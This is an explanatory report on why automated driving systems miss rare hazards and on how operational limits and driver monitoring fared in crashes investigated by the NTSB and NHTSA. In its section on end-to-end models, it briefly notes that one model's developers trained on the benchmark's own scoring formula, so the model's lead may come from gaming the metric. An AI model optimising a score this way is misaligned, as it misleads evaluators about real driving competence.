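These calculations assume that engineers can fix a hazard after meeting it once. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in Nature Communications, Liu and Feng (2024) explain that a neural network may learn little from a rare event even when the data contain it, because almost all driving data are uneventful and the useful examples have little effect on training.

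They express this as a theorem about the gradient, which the training program estimates from a limited sample of examples. They assume that ordinary examples move the weights in random directions that cancel out on average, and only safety-critical examples move them consistently. Leaving out the ordinary examples then gives the same average gradient with much less variance. If a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, the variance of the estimate from all examples is at least 1/ρ times that of the estimate without the ordinary ones. With one critical example in a million, the program would need about a million times as many examples to reach the same precision.

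The first assumption is strong for a detector. Pictures of ordinary pedestrians and bicycles contribute more than zero, because they teach a network a lot that helps it recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The assumption fits better in Liu and Feng's earlier work, where they trained simulated cars to provoke crashes and most uneventful driving contained nothing to learn from. They write that the conditions mainly keep the theory simple and that the problem does not strictly depend on them. The factor of a million is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of any real detector.

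Developers can give rare examples more weight in training or create altered copies of them. Liu and Feng report that these methods usually work for imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare examples, but the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. With very large weights, a single labelling mistake can distort the training, and the network may memorise the few rare pictures it has.

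Safer cars also make the remaining problem harder to solve, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), adds that the training data should include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn what distinguishes the two.

Liu and Feng write that the shape of the distribution is "not essential", which is compatible with Koopman's argument because they are discussing different stages. Koopman is concerned with how many kinds of hazard a fleet will ever meet, which depends on the shape, while Liu and Feng are concerned with how much a network learns from the hazards it does meet, which depends on how rare they are.

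### Searching a fleet's recordings

The most direct remedy is to search a company's existing recordings for more examples of rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E* how their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo, did this to build a public dataset of difficult scenes.

Researchers building a dataset of rare driving situations first wrote search rules for categories such as construction zones, cyclists, animals or debris on the road, and vehicles cutting in. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the total. The finished dataset has 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long.

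This is an efficient way to find difficult scenes, but 0.03% of miles is still about three miles a year for someone who drives 10,000. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles has only a 47% chance of appearing in 6.39 million miles.

The search rules also rely on labels from Waymo's existing detection, tracking and prediction software. A rule for finding pedestrians who behave unexpectedly works only if that software has detected the pedestrian. Waymo partly avoids this dependence by using Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for certain unusual objects, and by selecting some scenes by hand. Somebody still has to think of the objects to search for or notice the scenes to select.

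Tesla has proposed another method, called shadow mode, in which the software compares its decisions with those of a human driver. If the driver brakes hard and the software would not have, the recording may show something the software missed, including objects not covered by any rule. Shadow mode reveals much less when the driver misses the object too, as can happen in low sun. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how well shadow mode works.

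### Simulated and generated scenes

Engineers can make a dangerous situation occur as often as they want in a simulator. They can still estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic by correcting for how much more often the situation occurs in simulation than on the road, a method called importance sampling. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) sets out the formula.

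Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in a million drives, so a simulator that copies normal traffic would need a million drives to produce one crash on average. Engineers instead simulate 10,000 drives and include the dangerous manoeuvre in half of them, which produces about 50 crashes. They multiply each crash by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, because the manoeuvre is that much rarer in reality. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is also one in a million. This method needs a hundredth of the drives and bases the estimate on about 50 crashes instead of one.

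Liu and Feng say the method becomes much less efficient when many road users interact over a long time. They report that their alternative, which trains the simulated traffic only on safety-critical moments, greatly reduces the noise.

The simulated traffic also has to be realistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of a roundabout where one car is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated cars don't keep the same distance from each other as real cars do, engineers can underestimate the crash rate. A driving system trained in that simulator may also behave wrongly in real traffic.

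Neither method can include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Developers can also generate artificial pictures of rare objects, but the software that generates them has itself learned from examples and may have gaps. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point to the "pesticide paradox" in software testing. Once engineers have fixed every fault that a set of tests can find, the software passes, but faults only slightly different from those the tests cover may remain. A simulator is therefore most useful for a known situation that recordings seldom contain, such as a trailer across the road at dawn.

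### Detecting objects that fit no category

Some software is designed to detect unfamiliar objects. One method, anomaly segmentation, scores each pixel by how little it resembles the training data and treats a group of high-scoring pixels as a possible unknown object. Researchers test this method on public benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, which contain road images with unusual objects.

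One common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly marks as unusual when it finds 95% of the unusual ones. At a rate of 5%, the software would wrongly mark about 100,000 pixels in a picture of two million. Software that scores well on a benchmark can therefore still be unusable for deciding when to brake, unless it groups the pixels into objects and checks them over several pictures.

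Engineers can use conformal calibration to set the rate of false alarms in advance. They score many ordinary pictures and choose a threshold that only 1% of the scores exceed. New ordinary pictures will then exceed it about 1% of the time. At ten pictures a second, this gives one false alarm every ten seconds on average. To get one an hour, engineers would have to lower the rate to 1 in 36,000 pictures, and with the higher threshold the system would miss more real objects.

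The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only while the road resembles the calibration pictures. It does not indicate how many unknown objects the system detects. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* (2026) applies the method to warnings that a car is losing stability. It notes that evaluations of rare failures always have too few examples.

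General obstacle detection divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each contains something solid. A trailer, an overturned truck and a sofa all appear as filled cubes, so the car can brake for them without classifying them. By tracking the filled cubes over time, the software can also estimate where an object is going. This could have been enough in Tempe, where Herzberg's earlier positions showed her moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

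Lidar measures the positions of solid surfaces almost directly. A car with only cameras has to estimate them with a neural network, so distribution shift can affect these estimates too. Steam or spray may look solid, and small objects are hard to detect in time. At 68 metres, the stopping distance from 69 mph, a piece of debris 20 centimetres high spans only 0.17 degrees, so a lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart would hit it with one or two beams.

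### Driving models tested on rare scenes

Another approach is to build models that generalise better from the examples they have. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours because they already know a lot about the world. Language models that also process pictures have learned from far more than driving data, so they may recognise an object that never appeared in any driving dataset.

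Waymo's dataset tests these and other end-to-end models, which turn camera pictures directly into a path. Each model receives pictures from a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can take off more if a path has several faults.

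A model gets the full score of a rated path if its own path stays close enough to it. At normal speeds, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond these limits the score drops quickly, so a path that exceeds them by 20% at both times gets 6.3 instead of 10. The minimum score is 4, even for a model that turns right when every rated path turns left.

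| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network using three cameras | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model, which forms a path by refining random noise | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Language model | 7.986 |

The best model, Poutine, is a language model that reasons in words before it chooses a path, but another model of this type performs barely better than the small network. Poutine's developers used the benchmark's own scoring formula as the reward in training, so its lead may partly come from learning to score well on that formula.

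Xu and colleagues trained a simple model further on rare scenes, and its score on an internal test rose only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and drawing several answers from the model raised it to 7.39. They do not report how much these scores vary by chance.

All of these tests are open-loop, so the model's choices do not affect what happens next. If a model proposes a path too close to a cyclist, the cyclist does not swerve, and the model never has to recover from its mistake. Small errors cannot build up either, because every test starts from the position of the recorded car. The one-metre tolerance is also large compared with the gap between a car and a pedestrian. A score of 8 out of 10 therefore does not mean that a model handles 80% of rare situations safely.

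A model can score well on open-loop tests without using any information about the road. On nuScenes, an older dataset, researchers found that extending the car's past movement scored well without any camera images. Waymo chose difficult scenes and human ratings partly to avoid this problem.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also output their reasoning along with a path. NVIDIA has released a simulator with them for closed-loop tests, in which the model's choices change the scene. These tests can reveal errors that build up over time, but their results depend on how realistically the simulated road users react.

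### Was the crossing in Tempe rare?

More data and better models can help with situations that are rare on the road, but statistics on pedestrian deaths suggest that the Tempe crash did not involve one. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed in US traffic in 2024, 73% of them away from intersections and 76% in the dark.

The fact sheet does not give the share of pedestrian deaths that happen both away from intersections and in the dark, but it must be at least 73% + 76% − 100% = 49%. If location and light were unrelated, it would be 55%. About half of all pedestrian deaths, or some 3,500 a year, therefore happen in these conditions, as Herzberg's did.

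Most pedestrian deaths already happened away from intersections when Uber was testing. The share was 73.8% in 2018 and stayed between 72.9% and 76.6% over the ten years of figures in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices.

Such pedestrians could account for a large share of deaths even if drivers rarely met them, because darkness and speed make each encounter more dangerous. Jackson and colleagues note that the US has no good national data on how far people walk, so nobody can calculate the risk per crossing. But most crossings do not end in a death, and Uber's test operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Koopman writes in slides on the crash that "Pedestrian in road is expected".

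To brake in time, the software mainly needed to detect that something the size of a person was moving towards the lane, and the bicycle made no difference to that. Few people push a bicycle across a road at night, but any crash becomes rare if it is described in enough detail.

The bicycle may have affected the classification. If Uber's training data contained few people pushing bicycles, more examples might have stopped the category from changing. The other errors came from rules that programmers had written, such as discarding an object's past positions and giving pedestrians no goal away from a crosswalk, so more training data would not have fixed them.

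It is harder to tell whether the death at Rimrock involved a rare situation. People on foot on fast roads are a known hazard. In 2024, 1,162 pedestrians died on interstates, freeways and expressways, and Jackson and colleagues explain that pedestrians on these roads include stranded motorists and emergency workers. Glare is probably a less common factor. NHTSA's fact sheet has no category for it, and only 4% of pedestrian deaths happen at dawn or dusk. Training data may therefore contain few examples of a person in low-sun glare on an interstate. But low sun occurs on most clear evenings, so a company with millions of cars could collect plenty of recordings in which glare impairs its cameras, even if few of them show a person on the road.

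## Limits on where a system may drive, and the human who must step in

A manufacturer whose software cannot recognise everything can protect people either by restricting the software to roads and weather it can handle, known as its operational design domain (ODD), or by making a human responsible for noticing what it misses. Driverless cars rely mainly on the restrictions, while driver-assistance systems rely mainly on the human.

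### Writing an ODD

A computer can enforce an ODD only if each condition in it is precise enough to test. The fragment below is an invented example for a system that steers and brakes on highways.

| Condition | Permitted | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Divided highway with access by ramps only; no junctions or driveways | Satellite position and a stored map |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph, and never above the posted limit | Wheel sensors, map, camera images of signs |
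| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Camera |
| Light | Day or night, unless the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the direction of travel | Clock, position and heading |
| Weather | No snow; visibility of at least 150 metres | Cameras and other sensors |

The 150-metre figure allows for the 104 metres a driver needs to react and stop from 65 mph, plus a margin for late alerts.

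The operational design domain (ODD) also has to specify what the system does when a condition is no longer met. A driver-assistance system can sound an alert and return control to the driver, but a driverless car has to detect the change early enough to slow down and stop somewhere safe by itself.

Manufacturers' published lists can be much less precise. According to the NTSB, Tesla's owner's manual at the time of the Delray Beach crash described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It ruled out city streets, winding roads with "sharp curves" and bad weather with "poor visibility". Drivers can't tell from this how much fog makes Autopilot unsuitable, and a programmer would have to choose a visibility threshold before the car could check for it.

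### Why "no cross traffic" is easier to enforce than "good visibility"

Whether a road has cross traffic depends on its layout, which changes slowly. A mapping company can survey a highway in advance and mark every junction, so the car only has to compare its position with the map. Ford does this for BlueCruise, whose hands-free mode works only on "Blue Zones", which are limited-access highways that Ford has approved and for which the car has a detailed map. The road at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, so even a crude map would have excluded it.

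Maps can still be wrong. A position error of a few metres can make the system treat a car on a service road as if it were on the highway beside it, and roadworks can change a road overnight. In one of the BlueCruise crashes described below, the map gave a speed limit of 55 mph where temporary signs showed 45.

Visibility can change within a minute, so the car has to measure it while driving, often with cameras that the same fog or glare impairs. A camera image that shows no car ahead may mean the road is empty or glare is hiding a car. Tesla's degradation detection was supposed to distinguish these cases, but in the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, it did so too late or not at all.

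Low sun is easier to check for than some other causes of poor visibility, because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location. It could therefore enforce the table's rule about low sun without using a camera. However, the system would then switch off on many clear evenings when the cameras would have worked well enough, and the rule would not cover dust or fog.

### The dispute over who enforces the limits

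After the Williston crash, the NTSB made three recommendations in 2017 about these two safeguards:

- **H-17-41** asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to install safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions for which they designed it.
- **H-17-42** asked the same six companies to develop better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged, and to alert drivers who are not.
- **H-17-38** asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying that manufacturers of Level 2 systems had installed safeguards of the kind described in H-17-41.

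The other five companies (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) replied. Tesla had not officially responded to either recommendation by January 2020. During the investigation of the Mountain View crash, however, it told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems under SAE's definitions, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

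This argument has some merit. A driver can see a flooded lane or a crowd leaving a stadium, neither of which appears on a map. A driver who is watching the road can also respond to a crossing truck even if the car cannot.

To judge where a system is safe to use, a driver has to know what it cannot do, and manufacturers do not always disclose this. The NTSB found that above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the Fords it investigated is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, such as one already stopped on the highway. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

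Tesla's argument also assumes that the driver is paying attention. If the system makes drivers less attentive, limiting where they can use it protects them when their attention lapses.

NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop a verification method. It said it would act if it found a trend of safety-related defects, or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. This approach avoids writing rules for a technology that is still changing, but a trend appears only after several crashes. The "performs as designed" test also misses crashes like the one at Delray Beach, where the automatic braking worked as designed but Tesla had not designed it to stop for crossing trucks.

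The NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. In its statement of probable cause for Delray Beach, the board found that Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method both contributed to the crash.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA eventually acted on a trend and investigated Autopilot. The investigation, EA22002, combined crash analysis, vehicle tests and studies of how drivers used the cars, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

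On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about two million cars. The filing stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla had made clear it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The remedy was a five-part software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out.

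| Concern | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that automated steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes the change more noticeable by also cancelling cruise control |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring in the first moments |
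| Drivers disengage during the trip | A one-week suspension after repeated violations |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen in some models |

The second row describes the part of the recall closest to H-17-41. Tesla's update checked more strictly whether drivers were watching the road when they used Autopilot off the highway, but it did not stop them from using it there. A driver on a road like the one at Delray Beach, which had cross traffic and no traffic lights, might not have noticed any difference.

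On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the update was an adequate remedy. By then it had found 20 crashes of updated cars. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost control on a slippery surface, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering while cruise control stayed on. When NHTSA's test centre covered the camera inside a car, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to opt in to the new setting for switching Autopilot on, and could opt out again, even while driving.

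The 20 crashes alone do not establish that the update failed, because the old software might have led to more crashes over the same distance. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update, which would allow that comparison. The results are not public.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update by January 2026. This rate is very high for a recall because Tesla can send software over the air, but it measures only delivery. NHTSA asked in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) whether the update prevents misuse and use in unsuitable places, and does not appear to have published an answer.

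### The Benavides verdict

A jury in Miami considered similar questions in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and injured him.

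The jurors found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026). On 1 August 2025 they awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

According to Tesla's own manual, the company had not designed Autopilot for roads with intersections. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and stressed that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed. The jurors held McGee mainly responsible but also held Tesla partly responsible, which suggests that they accepted part of each side's case.

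In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in autumn 2026. Tesla argues that the crash was caused by the recklessness of the driver, McGee, and not by a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

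The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have asked the court to reject what they regard as a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agrees, manufacturers could be harder to hold liable for omitting safeguards that most of their competitors also omit. NHTSA made a similar comparison with the rest of the industry when it closed its Williston investigation. A safeguard may be uncommon because nobody has required it, which is a problem for both comparisons.

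### Why people stop watching

Limits on where a system may drive remove some hazards, and the human has to notice the rest. Automation complacency, the gradual loss of vigilance, makes this difficult even for conscientious drivers. If a system needs the driver to step in once every 5,000 miles and is used for 20 miles a day, the driver will watch the road for 250 days without having to act. Every uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary. If engineers improve the system so that it needs help a tenth as often, the interval grows to almost seven years, and the driver is probably even less ready when it fails.

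The NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and more recent on-road studies that found the same in cars. Drivers using Level 2 systems do more things unrelated to driving, and look away from the road for longer at a time, than when they drive manually. In one study, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In another, drivers did considerably more side tasks with a later version of a manufacturer's system than with an earlier one. The later version could steer for longer without interruption.

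In the extreme case of the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Joshua Brown's last trip, and the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Knowing the system's limits does not seem to be enough to ensure that a driver steps in. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it had investigated. It also cites an experiment in which some drivers saw the hazard coming and still did not act, because they expected the car to handle it.

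Drivers' expectations also vary with the product. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, although all three systems required constant supervision. People who choose one brand may already differ from other drivers, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from design or marketing.

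One possible remedy is to make the automation slightly less smooth. Some systems let the driver steer together with the software and keep the car less exactly centred in its lane. Drivers notice the small deviations and stay more involved. But customers may well prefer to buy the smoother system.

### How long it takes to take over

A driver taking over from an automated system has to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so.

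*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took control faster in urgent situations and when they could hear or feel the alert. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at something else took longer.

At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres every second, so even a driver who takes over within three seconds may travel about 94 metres before doing anything. A driver who takes the wheel quickly may also not yet understand the situation, and so may steer the wrong way.

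These experiments mostly measure how people respond when the car alerts them to take over. In a failure of recognition, the car may never give an alert, because the software has not detected anything wrong. The drivers at Williston and Delray Beach got no warning, so each would have had to be watching the road already to notice the truck.

### Steering sensors and eye-tracking cameras

Manufacturers have therefore added sensors that check whether the driver is watching. The older method measures torque, the small twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. It is cheap, but it doesn't detect where the driver is looking. A driver can pass the check by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight on the wheel. An attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a needless warning.

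The first warning can also come late. In the Delray Beach car, the delay before the first visual alert shortened as speed rose, from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph it was about 25 seconds, long enough for the car to travel almost half a mile. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash, which was too short to trigger an alert.

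A camera pointed at the driver's face can estimate where the driver is looking, which is much closer to what matters. How well this works depends on the rules the software applies to the estimate. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the system alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but any look ahead of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, with eyes off the road 96% of the time, and never get an alert.

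Euro NCAP has stricter criteria for its top scores.

| | First alert | What resets the timer |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, Delray Beach (2019) | About 25 seconds without steering torque at 69 mph | Torque on the wheel |
| Ford Mustang Mach-E (2022) | 5 seconds looking away | A 0.2-second look at the road |
| Euro NCAP criteria | 3 seconds looking away, or 10 seconds in total within 30 | For the 10-second total, a 2-second look at the road |

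The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The US has no equivalent standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA has continued its research, but SAE never replied to the NTSB. In 2026 the NTSB rated six manufacturers' responses to H-17-42, its 2017 recommendation on sensing driver engagement. It found five acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the sixth manufacturer in that passage, but it is probably Tesla, the only company that had not replied by 2020.

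### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Two fatal crashes within nine days involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which had both safeguards. Each car was in hands-free BlueCruise mode, so it was on a highway that Ford had approved and a camera was watching the driver.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Its driver was impaired by alcohol, which may be why he had stopped there. According to WTOP, a driver who avoided the Honda told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

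The Ford's driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between these glances he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds at most. Each look ahead reset the monitoring system's timer, and the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

According to the NTSB, he had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds over the last 30 seconds. This exceeds Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds, so a system built to those criteria should have warned him about his repeated glances.

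Another warning might not have saved anyone. The Ford had already warned its driver to watch the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead, more than three times the distance the Ford needed to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The driver looked up and then went back to the screen. The alert warned him that he was looking away, but it could not warn him about the Honda because the Ford had not identified it as a hazard.

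At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius had stopped in the left lane, and another car swerved around them just before the Mach-E arrived. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Prosecutors charged the Mach-E's driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had not reached trial when the NTSB concluded its investigation in March 2026.

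The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and may also have used cannabis. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the impact. A picture taken two seconds before the impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators re-created the driver's position in a similar car, with another person looking directly at a phone held between him and the road. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so the system cannot use gaze direction alone to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.

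### Why the Fords did not brake

Neither car slowed before the impact. Above 65 mph, the cruise control was not meant to respond to stationary vehicles, and both Fords were going faster. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking had no such limit, but it required high confidence from the radar and camera combined. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at high speed.

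In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data about the crash, so it is unknown whether the car failed to detect the Honda or detected it with too little confidence to brake.

A map could not have prevented the San Antonio crash, because the highway was suitable until a car stopped on it. An ODD can exclude junctions, but a car can stop on any highway. A speed limit in the ODD would have been more useful. If BlueCruise had worked only up to 65 mph, its design would at least have allowed the cruise control to react. Ford instead let drivers use the hands-free mode at up to 80 mph and a hands-on version at up to 113 mph.

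The Philadelphia car had a function that could have kept its speed closer to the limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the function on, they could set it to 20 mph above the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph through the roadworks.

The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It named distraction as the probable cause of the San Antonio crash, and impairment and distraction as the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed in San Antonio, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed control in Philadelphia.

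The NTSB praised Ford for using a map to restrict where hands-free mode works and a camera to monitor drivers. It recommended that the monitoring system add up repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers can currently switch it off. It asked the Department of Transportation for general guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do.

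Ford told Reuters that it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using highway driver assistance hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road.

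According to a log Xiaomi published of the last seconds, the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) when the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and started to slow the car. About a second later the driver took control, steered and braked. The collision came two to four seconds after the warning, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 km/h. At that speed the car still had about 70% of its original kinetic energy.

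At 116 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 48 metres before braking, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 74 metres. A car at a constant 116 km/h covers those 122 metres in 3.8 seconds. At best, the warning gave an alert driver who braked hard and did nothing else barely enough time to stop.

The drivers in the Ford crashes did not respond to a hazard they had time to see. The driver in Anhui responded within about a second, so better attention monitoring might have made little difference unless it had led the driver to notice the roadworks before the system did. Earlier detection or a lower speed near the roadworks would have helped more. However, the log comes from the manufacturer and does not show when an attentive person could first have seen the barrier.

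China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responded in mid-April 2025 by meeting with carmakers and telling them not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving". It also tightened control over software updates to cars already on the road. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, with requirements for monitoring the driver. The advertising rule addresses drivers' expectations and the draft standard their attention, but neither would by itself give a driver more time to react when the software recognises an obstacle late.

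### Whether supervised systems are a net benefit

Manufacturers argue that these crashes have to be weighed against those that driver assistance prevents. Software does not get tired, and it keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead when the driver's attention slips. When the driver is attentive, both the driver and the system can detect a hazard. For years Tesla has published figures in which its cars travel several times as far between crashes with Autopilot on as the average American car does. Ford and other companies emphasise that their systems assist drivers rather than replace them.

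Tesla's comparison is weak evidence because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile, and because the average American car is older than the average Tesla. A better comparison would use similar cars with and without the system.

In a study by the insurers' research institute IIHS, Cicchino (2024) compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance functions, such as automatic emergency braking. After accounting for differences such as headlights, she found that the cars with Level 2 systems did not have a lower crash rate. The NTSB reports her conclusion that Level 2 systems are convenience features more than safety features.

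This result counts strongly against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one. The study counted cars that had the system, whether or not the driver was using it. If drivers use a system for 10% of their miles and it prevents 30% of crashes in those miles, total crashes drop by only about 3%. A change that small is hard to detect, whether it is a decrease or an increase. The BMWs were from the 2013 to 2017 model years and the Nissans from 2017 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

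Manufacturers often sell automatic emergency braking together with automated steering. Emergency braking measurably reduces crashes, and it works in the background while a person drives. Automated steering gives the driver less to do, which encourages them to look away. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off the driving too. A car could have emergency braking without hands-free steering, so the lives that emergency braking saves are not an argument for hands-free driving.

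### A wrong answer from a remote worker in Austin

Driverless cars have no one at the wheel to become complacent, but some still depend on people. When the software in a Waymo car has low confidence about a situation, it can send a question and the car's data to Waymo's remote assistance workers. The car continues to drive itself.

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, which requires other vehicles to wait. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. These are preliminary NTSB findings, as reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing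 school bus* (2026).

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The preliminary findings do not explain the worker's mistake, which may have been caused by a poor or delayed picture, time pressure or carelessness.

In this case the software responded correctly at first, and the human made the error. The two checks were also not independent, since the car had enough evidence to stop but resumed on one word from a person more than a thousand miles away. Because wrongly passing a bus can kill a child and an unnecessary wait lasts only a minute or so, Waymo could require stronger confirmation before the car resumes, such as a second worker's agreement or a clear view of the bus's arms folding back.

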